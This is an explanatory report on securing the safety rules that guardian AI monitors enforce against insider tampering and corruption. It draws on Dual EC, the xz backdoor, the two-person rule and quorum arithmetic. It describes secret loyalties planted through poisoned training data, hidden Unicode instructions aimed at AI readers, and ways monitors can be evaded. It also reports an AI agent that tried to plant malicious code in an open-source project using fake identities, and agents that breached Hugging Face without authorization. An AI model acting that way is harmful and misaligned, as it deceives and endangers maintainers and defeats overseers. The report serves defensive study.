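# Protecting the rules that guardian AI systems enforce from tampering and corruption

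## What a guardian AI's rules are and who might alter them

A guardian AI is an AI system that monitors other AI systems or people, checks each action they propose against safety rules written by humans, and blocks the actions those rules forbid. Software companies already offer modest versions, mostly to supervise AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to send email, move money, edit files or run code for someone. Nobody has yet built a strong guardian, one that could reliably restrain the most capable AI systems.

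A guardian AI can fail by misjudging an action, or by correctly applying altered rules that let the wrong actions through. Anyone who can quietly change the rules controls the guardian, however good its judgement. Protection must therefore cover both the rule text, which is the authoritative written or formal version of the rules, and the authoring pipeline, which is every step from the first draft of a rule to the moment the guardian enforces it.

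### What exists today

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a monitor that inspects an action by a tool-using agent before it executes and blocks, rewrites or escalates it. The monitor may be wrong about whether an action breaks the policy, which is one reason the paper does not guarantee universal safety. Bitdefender's AI Guardian, a Mac program now in public beta, is a simple example of such a monitor. According to TechRadar's *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting*, it compares each operation an agent requests with rules the user has set, returns a verdict (allowed, flagged or blocked) and records the decision. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) covers research prototypes that go further, such as GuardAgent, which turns written safety requests into executable code, and R²-Guard, which combines a trained detector with safety rules in formal logic.

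IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, includes a small pipeline for writing rules. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), the user writes a "constitution" in plain English, and a language model compiles it into rules for each tool. Other components generate test cases to find gaps and contradictions, check the compiled rules against the original intent and refine them. The supervised agent cannot modify its policy files or the audit logs. Provos describes the project as an early research effort.

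Larger companies have moved in the same direction. In October 2026 Microsoft announced Guardian Agents, AI agents that supervise a company's other agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice-president, arguing that a model should not be its own security authority and that the controls must sit outside it, where it cannot tamper with them. The agents belong to a wider system, Project Perception, which was still not widely available according to Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security*. Nvidia has put part of its safeguard into hardware. Its Sentry monitor runs on a separate processor and, by the company's account, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. But Sentry enforces predetermined boundaries, as Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill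 switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* points out. The separate processor keeps the agent away from the enforcement but does not stop a person from setting the wrong boundary.

Proposals for stronger guardians are further from use. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that another system's action causes harm and block the action if the risk crosses a threshold. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents the theoretical case for the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the main result, that under stated conditions training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous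 predictor. Bengio says such a system must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports. Even if a guardian met this standard, somebody would still have to choose the threshold, which is part of the rule text.

Other ideas are less developed. Late in 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk exchanged posts about a "hall monitor" AI for swarms of agents. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float ‘hall monitor-type’ AI* found the exchange short on detail.

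### One rule and one character

A guardian AI in a data centre might enforce the rule "No training run above 10^26 operations may start without a passed safety evaluation." Operations are the additions and multiplications a computer performs while it trains a model, and their total roughly measures the run's size. The guardian would read each request to start a run, check the planned total, and refuse the request if the total is over the limit and no passed evaluation is on file. This rule is invented, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, each with an extra processor that could enforce a very similar one, e.g., that any model trained above a certain number of operations must include particular safety features.

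An insider now changes the exponent from 26 to 27. The sentence is still grammatical and still looks strict, but the limit is ten times higher. A data centre that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 after about twelve days and 10^27 after nearly four months, so every run between those lengths now escapes evaluation. Ordinary testing may well miss the change, because the guardian will still correctly refuse a run of 10^28 operations. Only a request between the two limits exposes it.

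Where could the insider do it? The pipeline has eight stages, and each offers an opening.

| Stage | What happens | How 26 could become 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A drafter writes the rule, perhaps with an AI assistant | The drafter or the assistant enters the wrong figure |
| Review | Specialists read the draft and correct it | A reviewer puts the edit among dozens of harmless ones |
| Approval | The approvers, whose consent counts towards adoption, accept a final version | Somebody swaps the file between the discussion and the vote |
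| Signature | A key holder signs the approved file | Somebody hands the key holder a different file |
| Publication | The organization posts the text and sends it to the guardian's operators | A web editor or a courier alters one of the copies |
| Loading or training | Operators load the text into the guardian, or train a model to follow it | An engineer edits the loaded file, or adds training examples that treat larger runs as permitted |
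| Operation | The guardian checks real requests | An administrator edits the running copy |
| Amendment | The organization revises the rule | Somebody presents 27 as the correction of a typing error |

An early change has to get past several readers, but once it does, every later stage treats the wrong number as correct. A late change may not be read by anyone, but it leaves the guardian with a text that differs from the approved one, so a simple comparison can find it. In 2025, xAI reported an unauthorized late change of this kind to the instructions of its chatbot Grok. Tampering during training is harder to find because a trained model contains no sentence where one could check the digit. Tampered training data may even give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests.

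### Who might do it

An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access to some step of the pipeline. One insider acting alone can tamper with some steps, such as the draft, the posted copy or the loaded file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret modifications of AI systems, list foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance among insiders' motives. They also observe that junior engineers have hands-on access to training data and model weights but attract less attention than executives. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

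A faction is a group of insiders who act together. Its members can work at several stages of a rule change, with one drafting it, another reviewing it and a third approving it. Requiring a colleague to check the change does little good if the colleague belongs to the faction.

An outsider with stolen credentials can do whatever the victim's account can do. In an invented scenario that opens the report by Banerjee and Aarne, foreign operatives trick several engineers into giving up their credentials, study the company's data filters from the inside, and then plant poisoned data, designed to pass those filters, in public code. They never need to edit the model. An attacker could use the same method against a rule text by reading the review procedure and then writing a change that satisfies it. Outsiders can also recruit someone who already works at the company, which blurs the line between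 outsiders and insiders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* forecasts that several states will have covert insider access to the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. The forecast could be wrong, but a defender who assumes it is wrong takes a considerable risk.

An AI agent with write access could also alter the rules, and software already helps to write them. *AgentGuardian* (2026) presents a system that learns access rules for agents automatically and can update them periodically. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Guardian Agents use what they learn to strengthen policies, though people keep control of objectives and consequential decisions. In IronCurtain, the supervised agent cannot modify the policy files, but the language model that compiles them writes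 every line. Such a model could change a 26 to a 27 in a rule by mistake, or because a document it was reading contained a hidden instruction.

In work published in June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models probably lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to attack the integrity of an AI system deliberately, though future models might have them. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) describes the incident as an unauthorized breach. It does not refute Banerjee and Aarne's judgement, because breaking into a platform is different from subverting a rule text over months without discovery, but it does make it unwise to rely on models' lack of ability as a safeguard.

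The leadership has the most power to alter the rules. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives often have authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that would examine their conduct. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends "zero-trust" governance of the training pipeline, in which nobody, including executives, can skip a check because of their rank. However, leaders may not need to break any control, because they can often have the rule changed officially.

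### Tampering and corruption

Tampering is changing a rule without going through the authorized process, while corruption is using that process to adopt a rule that serves a hidden or private interest. Both can leave the guardian with identically worded rules. An engineer might tamper by editing the loaded file to say 10^27. A director who wants to spare the company an evaluation might corrupt the rule by using a misleading cost estimate to persuade the approvers that 10^27 was always the sensible figure.

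The standard technical defence, the digital signature, deals only with tampering. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any character of the file changes. A toy version can be worked out by hand. Computers store each character as a number (in the common ASCII table, N is 78 and o is 111). The toy hash starts at zero and, for each character, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the character's number and keeps only the last four digits. The first two letters of the example rule give 78 and then 78 × 31 + 111 = 2529. After all 84 characters, including spaces and the full stop, the total is 5084. Changing 26 to 27 in the rule makes it 3195.

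Anyone who recorded 5084 can now detect the altered digit without rereading the rule. But four digits allow only ten thousand fingerprints, so an insider could keep adding spaces or swapping synonyms until the altered rule also gave 5084. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, has 2^256 possible results, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and mixes its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

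An insider who can replace a rule may also be able to replace its recorded hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer's software combines the hash with a secret key, a very large number that only the signer holds, to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature against the file with a matching public key, which reveals nothing useful about the secret one. If a single character has changed, the check fails, and an insider without the secret key cannot produce a signature that fits the new text. This makes the rule text tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect an alteration but are not physically prevented from making one. Signing also protects models. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) the most promising defence against an attacker who swaps the whole model for a poisoned one.

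None of this stops the director with the cost estimate. The approvers accepted 27, the key holder signed it, and the text will correctly pass every authenticity check along the pipeline. A signature shows that someone holding the key endorsed exactly this file. It does not show whether the approvers understood the change or who stood to gain from it. Signatures also don't catch all tampering, because a thief who steals the key can sign any file.

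### Preventing, detecting and reversing

A defender can try to prevent an unwanted change to a guardian's rules, detect it, or undo it. These aims need different tools, and achieving one does not achieve the others. Defenders can use locked files and restricted accounts to prevent changes, and hashes and logs to detect them. Undoing a change requires a trustworthy copy of the old rule, someone with the authority to restore it, and a record of what the guardian permitted while the altered rule was in force.

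The time between a rule's alteration and its repair matters most. In the imagined data centre, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations lasts about 23 days. If the run starts on the day the insider alters the rule, a weekly comparison of hashes would find the change while somebody could still stop the run. A quarterly audit might find it only after the model was finished and perhaps already copied elsewhere, when restoring the digit would do nothing about the model. *AI Integrity* describes a similar delay on a much larger scale, in which a company discovers after nine months that its coding model is compromised. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code in any system updated since, so government and industry have to rewrite years of software.

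The aims can also conflict. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would accept a new ruleset only if all, or a large fraction, of the parties to an agreement signed it. This would strongly protect against bad changes, but if one did get through, a minority that benefited from it could block the repair by refusing to sign.

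## Drafting and review: how a bad rule gets past honest reviewers

Once the approvers have accepted a bad rule, the later safeguards protect it just as they would a good one. Approvers rarely have time to work through a long draft, so they depend heavily on the people who review it first. Honest reviewers can still let a bad rule through, as two well-documented cases from computer security show.

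### A standard with unexplained constants

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. They usually start from a little physical randomness and stretch it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard containing four such generators. Software makers far beyond the US government follow NIST's standards. One of the four generators, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency.

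Dual EC relies on two constants, P and Q. The standard printed both without explaining their origin. A version with small numbers shows why the origin matters. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and the published constants are Q = 5 and P = 10. The generator holds a secret number s, its state. At each step it outputs 5^s and then replaces its state with 10^s. If the state is 7, the output is 17 and the next state is 14. Someone who sees the 17 should have no way of finding the 14. But whoever chose the constants may know that 10 is 5^3 (125 leaves a remainder of 10). That person can cube 17 to get 4,913, take the remainder to get 14, and use it to compute every later output.

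With numbers this small, anyone could find the exponent 3 by trial and error. The real constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve, where points can be added together, and the secret is a number d such that P equals d times Q. Finding d from P and Q is far beyond any known computer. But *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) shows that for someone who already knows d, a single output is nearly enough. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, so the attacker needs to try at most 65,536 possibilities.

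The drafters had early warning. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and one of the standard's two listed authors, asked a fellow drafter, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that the drafters could have generated Q so that nobody held the private key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered. By Kelsey's account, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible back door in 2005 to the American committee preparing a parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way and that existing devices used them. NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own constants, but it recommended against doing so and denied certification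 to products that did.

In the spring of 2006, outside cryptographers raised a different objection. They showed that Dual EC's output had a slight statistical bias. The obvious remedy was to release fewer bits at each step, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. NIST published the standard that June without fixing the bias. In August 2007, Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the possible back door at a public conference. NIST kept the algorithm on the grounds that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers.

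In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported in December that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its software libraries. To test how much harm the back door could do, Bernstein, Lange and several colleagues replaced the constants in four software libraries with ones whose secret they knew. On a small computing cluster, they broke connections made with one library in under three seconds. Connections made with other libraries took between one and about three hours to break.

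The actual d has never become public. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and did not object to others choosing different constants. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule and the instruction to Johnson. The agency had not publicly explained either one when Bernstein and colleagues wrote. NIST dropped the algorithm in *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014), nearly seven years after the public warning, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version without it.

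*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) lists four things that went wrong among the honest participants: NIST depended on the NSA for expertise it lacked in elliptic curves, the editing committee ignored or played down outside comments, Dual EC had a champion on that committee, and the records were poor. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes a more general diagnosis from NIST's staff. They had asked themselves whether they believed there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. Reviewers of a guardian's rules face the same choice of question. Few people want to accuse a colleague of dishonesty, but reviewers can avoid doing so by asking whether a rule would still be safe if its drafter were dishonest.

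### Years of earned trust

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many Linux systems include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements in October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what followed. The early contributions were harmless and often useful. In the spring of 2022, two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, appeared on the project's mailing list, complained about slow progress and called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. The complaints continued. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer, and by December Jia Tan could change the code directly. Many of the email addresses behind the complaints have turned up nowhere else on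 the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people.

Jia Tan then waited another fourteen months before adding the attack code to the project in February 2024. The code was disguised as test data, among the damaged and odd-looking files that programmers keep to check how a compression program handles errors. Nobody can read such files as text, and according to a notice much older than the attack, many of them had no better source code than the files themselves. An altered script extracted the hidden code and built it into the program. Jia Tan put this script in the release package but not in the public source code. On affected machines, the hidden code let the attacker run commands without logging in, through ssh, the program that administrators use for remote access. When testing tools reported errors, Jia Tan replaced the files and said the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

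*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes how Freund discovered the attack. He noticed that ssh logins were using a lot of processing power. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3, and he traced the extra half second to xz. He was not a security researcher and had not been reviewing the program. When he found the backdoor, the compromised versions had reached mainly pre-release editions of Linux. According to The Intercept (2024), his inadvertent discovery averted a large-scale security catastrophe.

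A reviewer who checks less carefully because a drafter's last fifty edits were sound is relying on the kind of trust that Jia Tan spent two years building before hiding a backdoor in XZ Utils' test files. A guardian's rules could have a similar hiding place, such as a long annex of sample decisions that operators load with the rules but reviewers seldom open.

An AI agent has since tried a cruder version of the same approach without being told to. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing several models on cyber challenges, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The human maintainer refused. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison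 quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The attempt lasted days at most, but an agent can keep up several identities for years with little effort, so attacks as patient as the one on xz may become more common.

### Text that people and machines read differently

Reviewers can judge only what they see, and the text on screen may differ from what the computer processes. Unicode, the system most computers use to number characters, includes some characters with no visible shape and others that make text display from right to left, as Arabic and Hebrew require. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that these direction characters can make program code display in one order while the computer processes it in another. A reviewer may then see a harmless comment where the computer runs an instruction. The method worked in several common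 programming languages, including C, Java and Python. The paper also covers lookalikes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letter a, which a computer treats as different characters even though a person cannot tell them apart.

In 2025 the company Pillar Security reported a related weakness in the rule files of AI coding assistants, which are shared, plain-language instructions for writing code. Invisible characters in such a file could carry instructions that the assistant would follow but a person opening the file would miss. A guardian built on a language model is vulnerable in much the same way. If someone hid an exception in the data-centre rule using these characters, reviewers would see only the limit of 10^26, but the guardian would read the exception too.

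Drafters can close this gap with a canonical plain form, meaning a single permitted way to write the text. For a rule in English, the form might allow only unaccented letters, digits, ordinary punctuation and single spaces. Software rejects any file that contains other characters. Reviewers read a display generated from the accepted file, and the guardian loads that same file. The software should reject a forbidden character rather than silently delete it, so that someone can find out how it got there.

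Ordinary formatting can also corrupt a rule. If a word processor shows the limit as 10 with a superscript 26, copying it into plain text may turn it into 1026, and the guardian would then require an evaluation for almost any computation. Writing "10^26" avoids this. The canonical form also makes hashes easier to compare, because copies that differ only in spacing would otherwise have different hashes. Rules in several languages need a longer list of permitted characters, which leaves more room for lookalikes. Restricting the characters also doesn't prevent someone from writing a bad rule with permitted ones.

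### How much reviewers catch

Most measurements of how well reviewers find flaws come from reviews of program code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

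The organizer's instructions to reviewers seem to matter a good deal. In an online experiment with 150 participants, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, found that telling reviewers to concentrate on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the code, brought no significant further improvement. Rule texts are shorter than programs and their reviewers may be specialists, so the exact rates carry over only loosely. Still, a reviewer asked to check a rule's wording will probably find faults in the wording and may never ask who would gain from the new number.

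Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each has an even chance of overlooking the changed exponent. Five people working independently will all overlook it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if all five work from the same summary of changes, and the drafter left the exponent out of it, they may all miss the change.

### AI as drafter and reviewer

Language models already write much of the new code at the companies that develop them, and in IronCurtain a model turns the user's plain-English rules into the ones the system enforces. A model can produce a new draft in minutes, but people still read at the same speed. A reviewer who gets forty pages of revisions every morning will start to skim, so the volume weakens review even when the drafts are good.

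Some evidence supports having a model review drafts as well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) compared critiques by models with critiques by people paid to review code, using model-written code into which contractors at OpenAI had inserted errors. The models caught more bugs, but they also invented problems that did not exist. People working with a model did so less often than the model alone. An AI reviewer is therefore worth having, since it does not get tired during a long review and can check every number in a draft against the previous version.

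Review by an AI model is a much weaker check when another copy of the same model wrote the draft. Both copies learned from the same data, so a misconception that led the drafter to choose a wrong figure may lead the reviewer to accept it. If poisoned training data has given the model a secret loyalty, the reviewer has that loyalty too. A hidden instruction in a background document can also affect both copies if both read the document.

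Using an AI reviewer from a different developer removes only some of the shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many models' mistakes and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers. A sensible review would pair an AI reviewer from another developer with a person who reads the rule itself rather than a model's summary. The AI reviewer should see the old and new rules before the drafter's explanation, since a persuasive explanation may be part of the attack.

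### Asking more of a draft

After Dual EC, NIST began to require more information about where a text comes from. Under the process in NIST (2016), the agency names a standard's authors, acknowledges any other agency that designed one of its algorithms, answers public comments, and publicly explains every substantive change to a draft. The same process would list the new exponent in the data-centre rule separately, with a name and a reason, so that nobody could hide it among dozens of harmless edits.

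But a name and a reason can both be false. Jia Tan supplied a name and plausible reasons throughout. NIST admits it cannot always list individual NSA contributors, because the law protects some of their identities. In March 2007 NIST revised Dual EC for a respectable technical reason, to limit the damage if someone stole the generator's internal state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the revision also repaired the back door in cases where it had stopped working, and that a simpler change would have achieved the stated aim better. Kelsey thought the procedural reforms might help but would mostly not be enough without more independent expertise and a different culture at NIST.

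Numbers in a rule need a justification that others can recompute. For the example rule, the drafter might write that the smallest model to fail a safety evaluation took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that dividing by a safety margin of about three gives 10^26. (These figures, like the rule, are invented.) Anyone who later proposes 10^27 has to challenge either the evaluation or the margin. The method has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise the drafter can choose whichever calculation gives the number they want.

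Cryptographers have faced this problem too. NIST confirmed that some of its recommended elliptic curves, which the NSA had generated, came from published starting values by a one-way calculation, but it could not say how many starting values the NSA had tried. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could find one in about a million attempts, and the curve would still match its published starting value. NIST's presenter told a panel of outside experts advising its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make this practical.

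Reviewers should also compare what the old and new rules do. Software can put the same requests to both versions and list every verdict that changes. For training runs without a passed evaluation, the result would look like this:

| Planned operations | Limit of 10^26 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 × 10^26 | Refused | Allowed |
| 9 × 10^26 | Refused | Allowed |
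| 2 × 10^27 | Refused | Refused |

The two middle rows are much harder to overlook than a single digit. To produce such rows, testers have to choose requests on both sides of every number in either version. If the rule is written in formal logic, software may be able to find every difference, but testers can only sample requests for a rule in ordinary language. This kind of comparison would not have exposed Dual EC's back door, because the output doesn't reveal it to anyone without d. It would also have missed the xz code, which responded only to a hidden command that no ordinary tester would send. Similarly, a guardian's rule with an exception for one obscure project code could pass thousands of test requests.

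Finding exceptions like that takes people with the time and incentive to look. An organization can pay outside specialists to review the draft as if an attacker had written it, with a bonus for each way they find to get a forbidden action past the rule. It can also plant known errors in the draft to measure how many the specialists catch. If they find six of ten, the absence of other reported errors is weak evidence that the rest of the draft is clean. Someone other than the drafter must keep the list of planted errors and remove every one before approval, since an insider could otherwise pass off a real attack as part of the exercise.

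Even a very good reviewer needs some power over the outcome. Cryptographers found both of Dual EC's flaws before NIST adopted it, but the drafters had no obligation to fix them. A stricter procedure would send a rule to the approvers only after its drafter had answered every objection in writing and someone outside the drafting team had accepted the answers. But a stubborn or dishonest reviewer could then hold up a good rule.

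## Requiring several people to approve a change

Reviewers can object to a rule, but somebody else decides whether to adopt it. If one director holds that power, an attacker has to deceive, bribe or impersonate only that director. The usual remedy is to require several people to approve each change. This makes it much harder for a lone insider to corrupt the rules, provided the approvers don't all fail for the same reason. However, anyone who must approve a change can block a good one as well as a bad one.

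### Two people at a weapon

The best-known version is the two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a weapon or a critical component. Each unit marks out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present for any task. If a person alone in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, this must be reported as a violation, even if the person touched nothing.

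Each of the two people must have a certificate of personal reliability, be trained, and know the task well enough to detect a mistake promptly, and each must act at once to stop one. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team. The guard who controls entry to the zone cannot pair with somebody inside it. The designers of the Minuteman missile launch controls placed the two key slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

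Requiring several people to approve a change guards against an insider acting alone and against one person's mistake. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. But two colluding people can defeat a two-person requirement. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards arranged to be on duty together and shot her. Russia's nuclear guards work in threes, which makes a conspiracy harder to form but not impossible.

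Much of this also applies to a guardian's rules. An approver who sees only a summary, or who doesn't know why 10^26 matters, could not promptly detect a wrong exponent and so would not count as a second person by the Air Force's standard. Under a similar standard for violations, the organization has a problem if one engineer can edit the approved file alone, even if the engineer never does. An auditor can find that problem in a list of account permissions without accusing anybody.

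### A missile alert that one officer could send

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii falsely warned of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message over the phone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also included the sentence "This is not a drill."

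One officer on the incoming shift later said he had heard only that sentence. He chose the live alert from a menu that also listed test alerts. When the software prompted him to confirm that he was sure, he clicked yes. If he believed the missile was real, he was already sure, so the prompt could not have helped.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the Senate that requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because the sender's colleagues had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. The agency that sent the alert had no such requirement, but it soon introduced one under which two officers must log in and validate every alert and test. The state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), recommended that the software require a supervisor's password, so that the second check would not depend on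 people remembering to do it.

McGinnis's conclusion holds because the officers understood the message differently. If the supervisor had left "exercise" out of the recording, a second officer would probably also have believed the missile was real and confirmed the alert.

Requiring a second approval also takes time. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) estimates that the agency would have only 12 to 15 minutes to warn the public of a real missile. Most changes to a guardian's rules can wait a day, but undoing a bad change may be urgent. In Hawaii, the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems. It had no procedure for a false alert, and Oliveira found that it mistakenly believed it had to consult the federal emergency agency, FEMA, first. Staff reached FEMA on the second attempt, and according to Wiley everyone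 on the call agreed within 45 seconds. An organization can avoid this kind of delay by writing down in advance who may withdraw a faulty rule and whose consent they do not need.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

A k-of-n quorum means that at least k of the n approvers must consent before a change takes effect. Suppose the data-centre rule has five approvers and any three can adopt a change. Each has a 5% chance of being compromised by a bribe, a deception or a stolen password, in which case a bad change would get their approval. Assume for now that these chances are independent, so one approver being compromised doesn't make it more likely that another is.

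The chance that three particular approvers are compromised and the other two are sound is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.011%. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, so the chance of exactly three is about 0.113%. The chances of exactly four and of all five add another 0.003%. The total is about 0.12%, against 5% for a single approver. In general, if each approver is compromised with probability p, the chance that at least k of n are is

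Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

The same formula gives the chance that absences will block a good change. If n − k + 1 approvers are missing or refuse, only k − 1 remain, one too few to approve it. With 3 of 5, three absences block the change. If each approver is unavailable 10% of the time, three or more are absent about 0.9% of the time. With 5 of 5, one absence is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

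| Quorum | Chance that compromised approvers can adopt a bad change | Chance that absences block a good change | Approvers who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% | 5 |

With a fixed number of approvers, each additional approval required means that one fewer person is needed to block a change. If an organization wants f compromised approvers to be unable to adopt or block a change on their own, the number of required approvals, k, must be at least f + 1, and there must be at least k + f approvers in total. It therefore needs at least 2f + 1 approvers, which is three to withstand one compromised approver and five to withstand two. Some bodies deliberately accept easier blocking, as states do when each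 insists on a veto.

If a system needs every keyholder to take part, one lost key can block the result, as happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) in 2025. Its members voted for three directors and four officers using Helios, an online voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the system needed all three parts to produce a result. This was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes, according to the association's statement, which *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes. When voting closed in November, one trustee had irretrievably lost his part, so the association could not find out who had won, even though the election had not been attacked.

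The association cancelled the result and ran the vote again. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election* reports that the trustee resigned and that the new election would need two of the three keys. A BBC report reposted on SoylentNews adds that the trustees would have a clear written procedure to follow. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance of failure is about 5.9% when all three keys are required and about 0.12% when two are. However, two dishonest trustees could now decrypt votes without the third.

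The IACR could repeat its election within weeks, but an organization that needs every approver's key to change a guardian's rules, including the rule that lists the approvers, could never change them again if it lost one key. It needs spare approvers, or a way to replace an approver, before a key goes missing.

### When approvers fail together

The figures in the table assume that each approver is compromised independently of the others, which is the weakest assumption behind them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single cause compromises every approver. The risk for 3 of 5 becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the earlier figure. Moving to 5 of 9 lowers it only to about 1.0%. No quorum, however large, can bring the risk below 1%, because the shared cause compromises every approver.

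Engineers know that backup systems can fail together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, each with its own backup pumps, and its makers regarded the loss of all three as practically impossible. Shrapnel from the explosion cut all three. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note that some managers believe a backup component halves the chance of failure. This is true only if the components fail independently, which they rarely do. A backup of the same design, for example, may have the same design error. A second component usually still reduces the risk, but by less than these managers expect.

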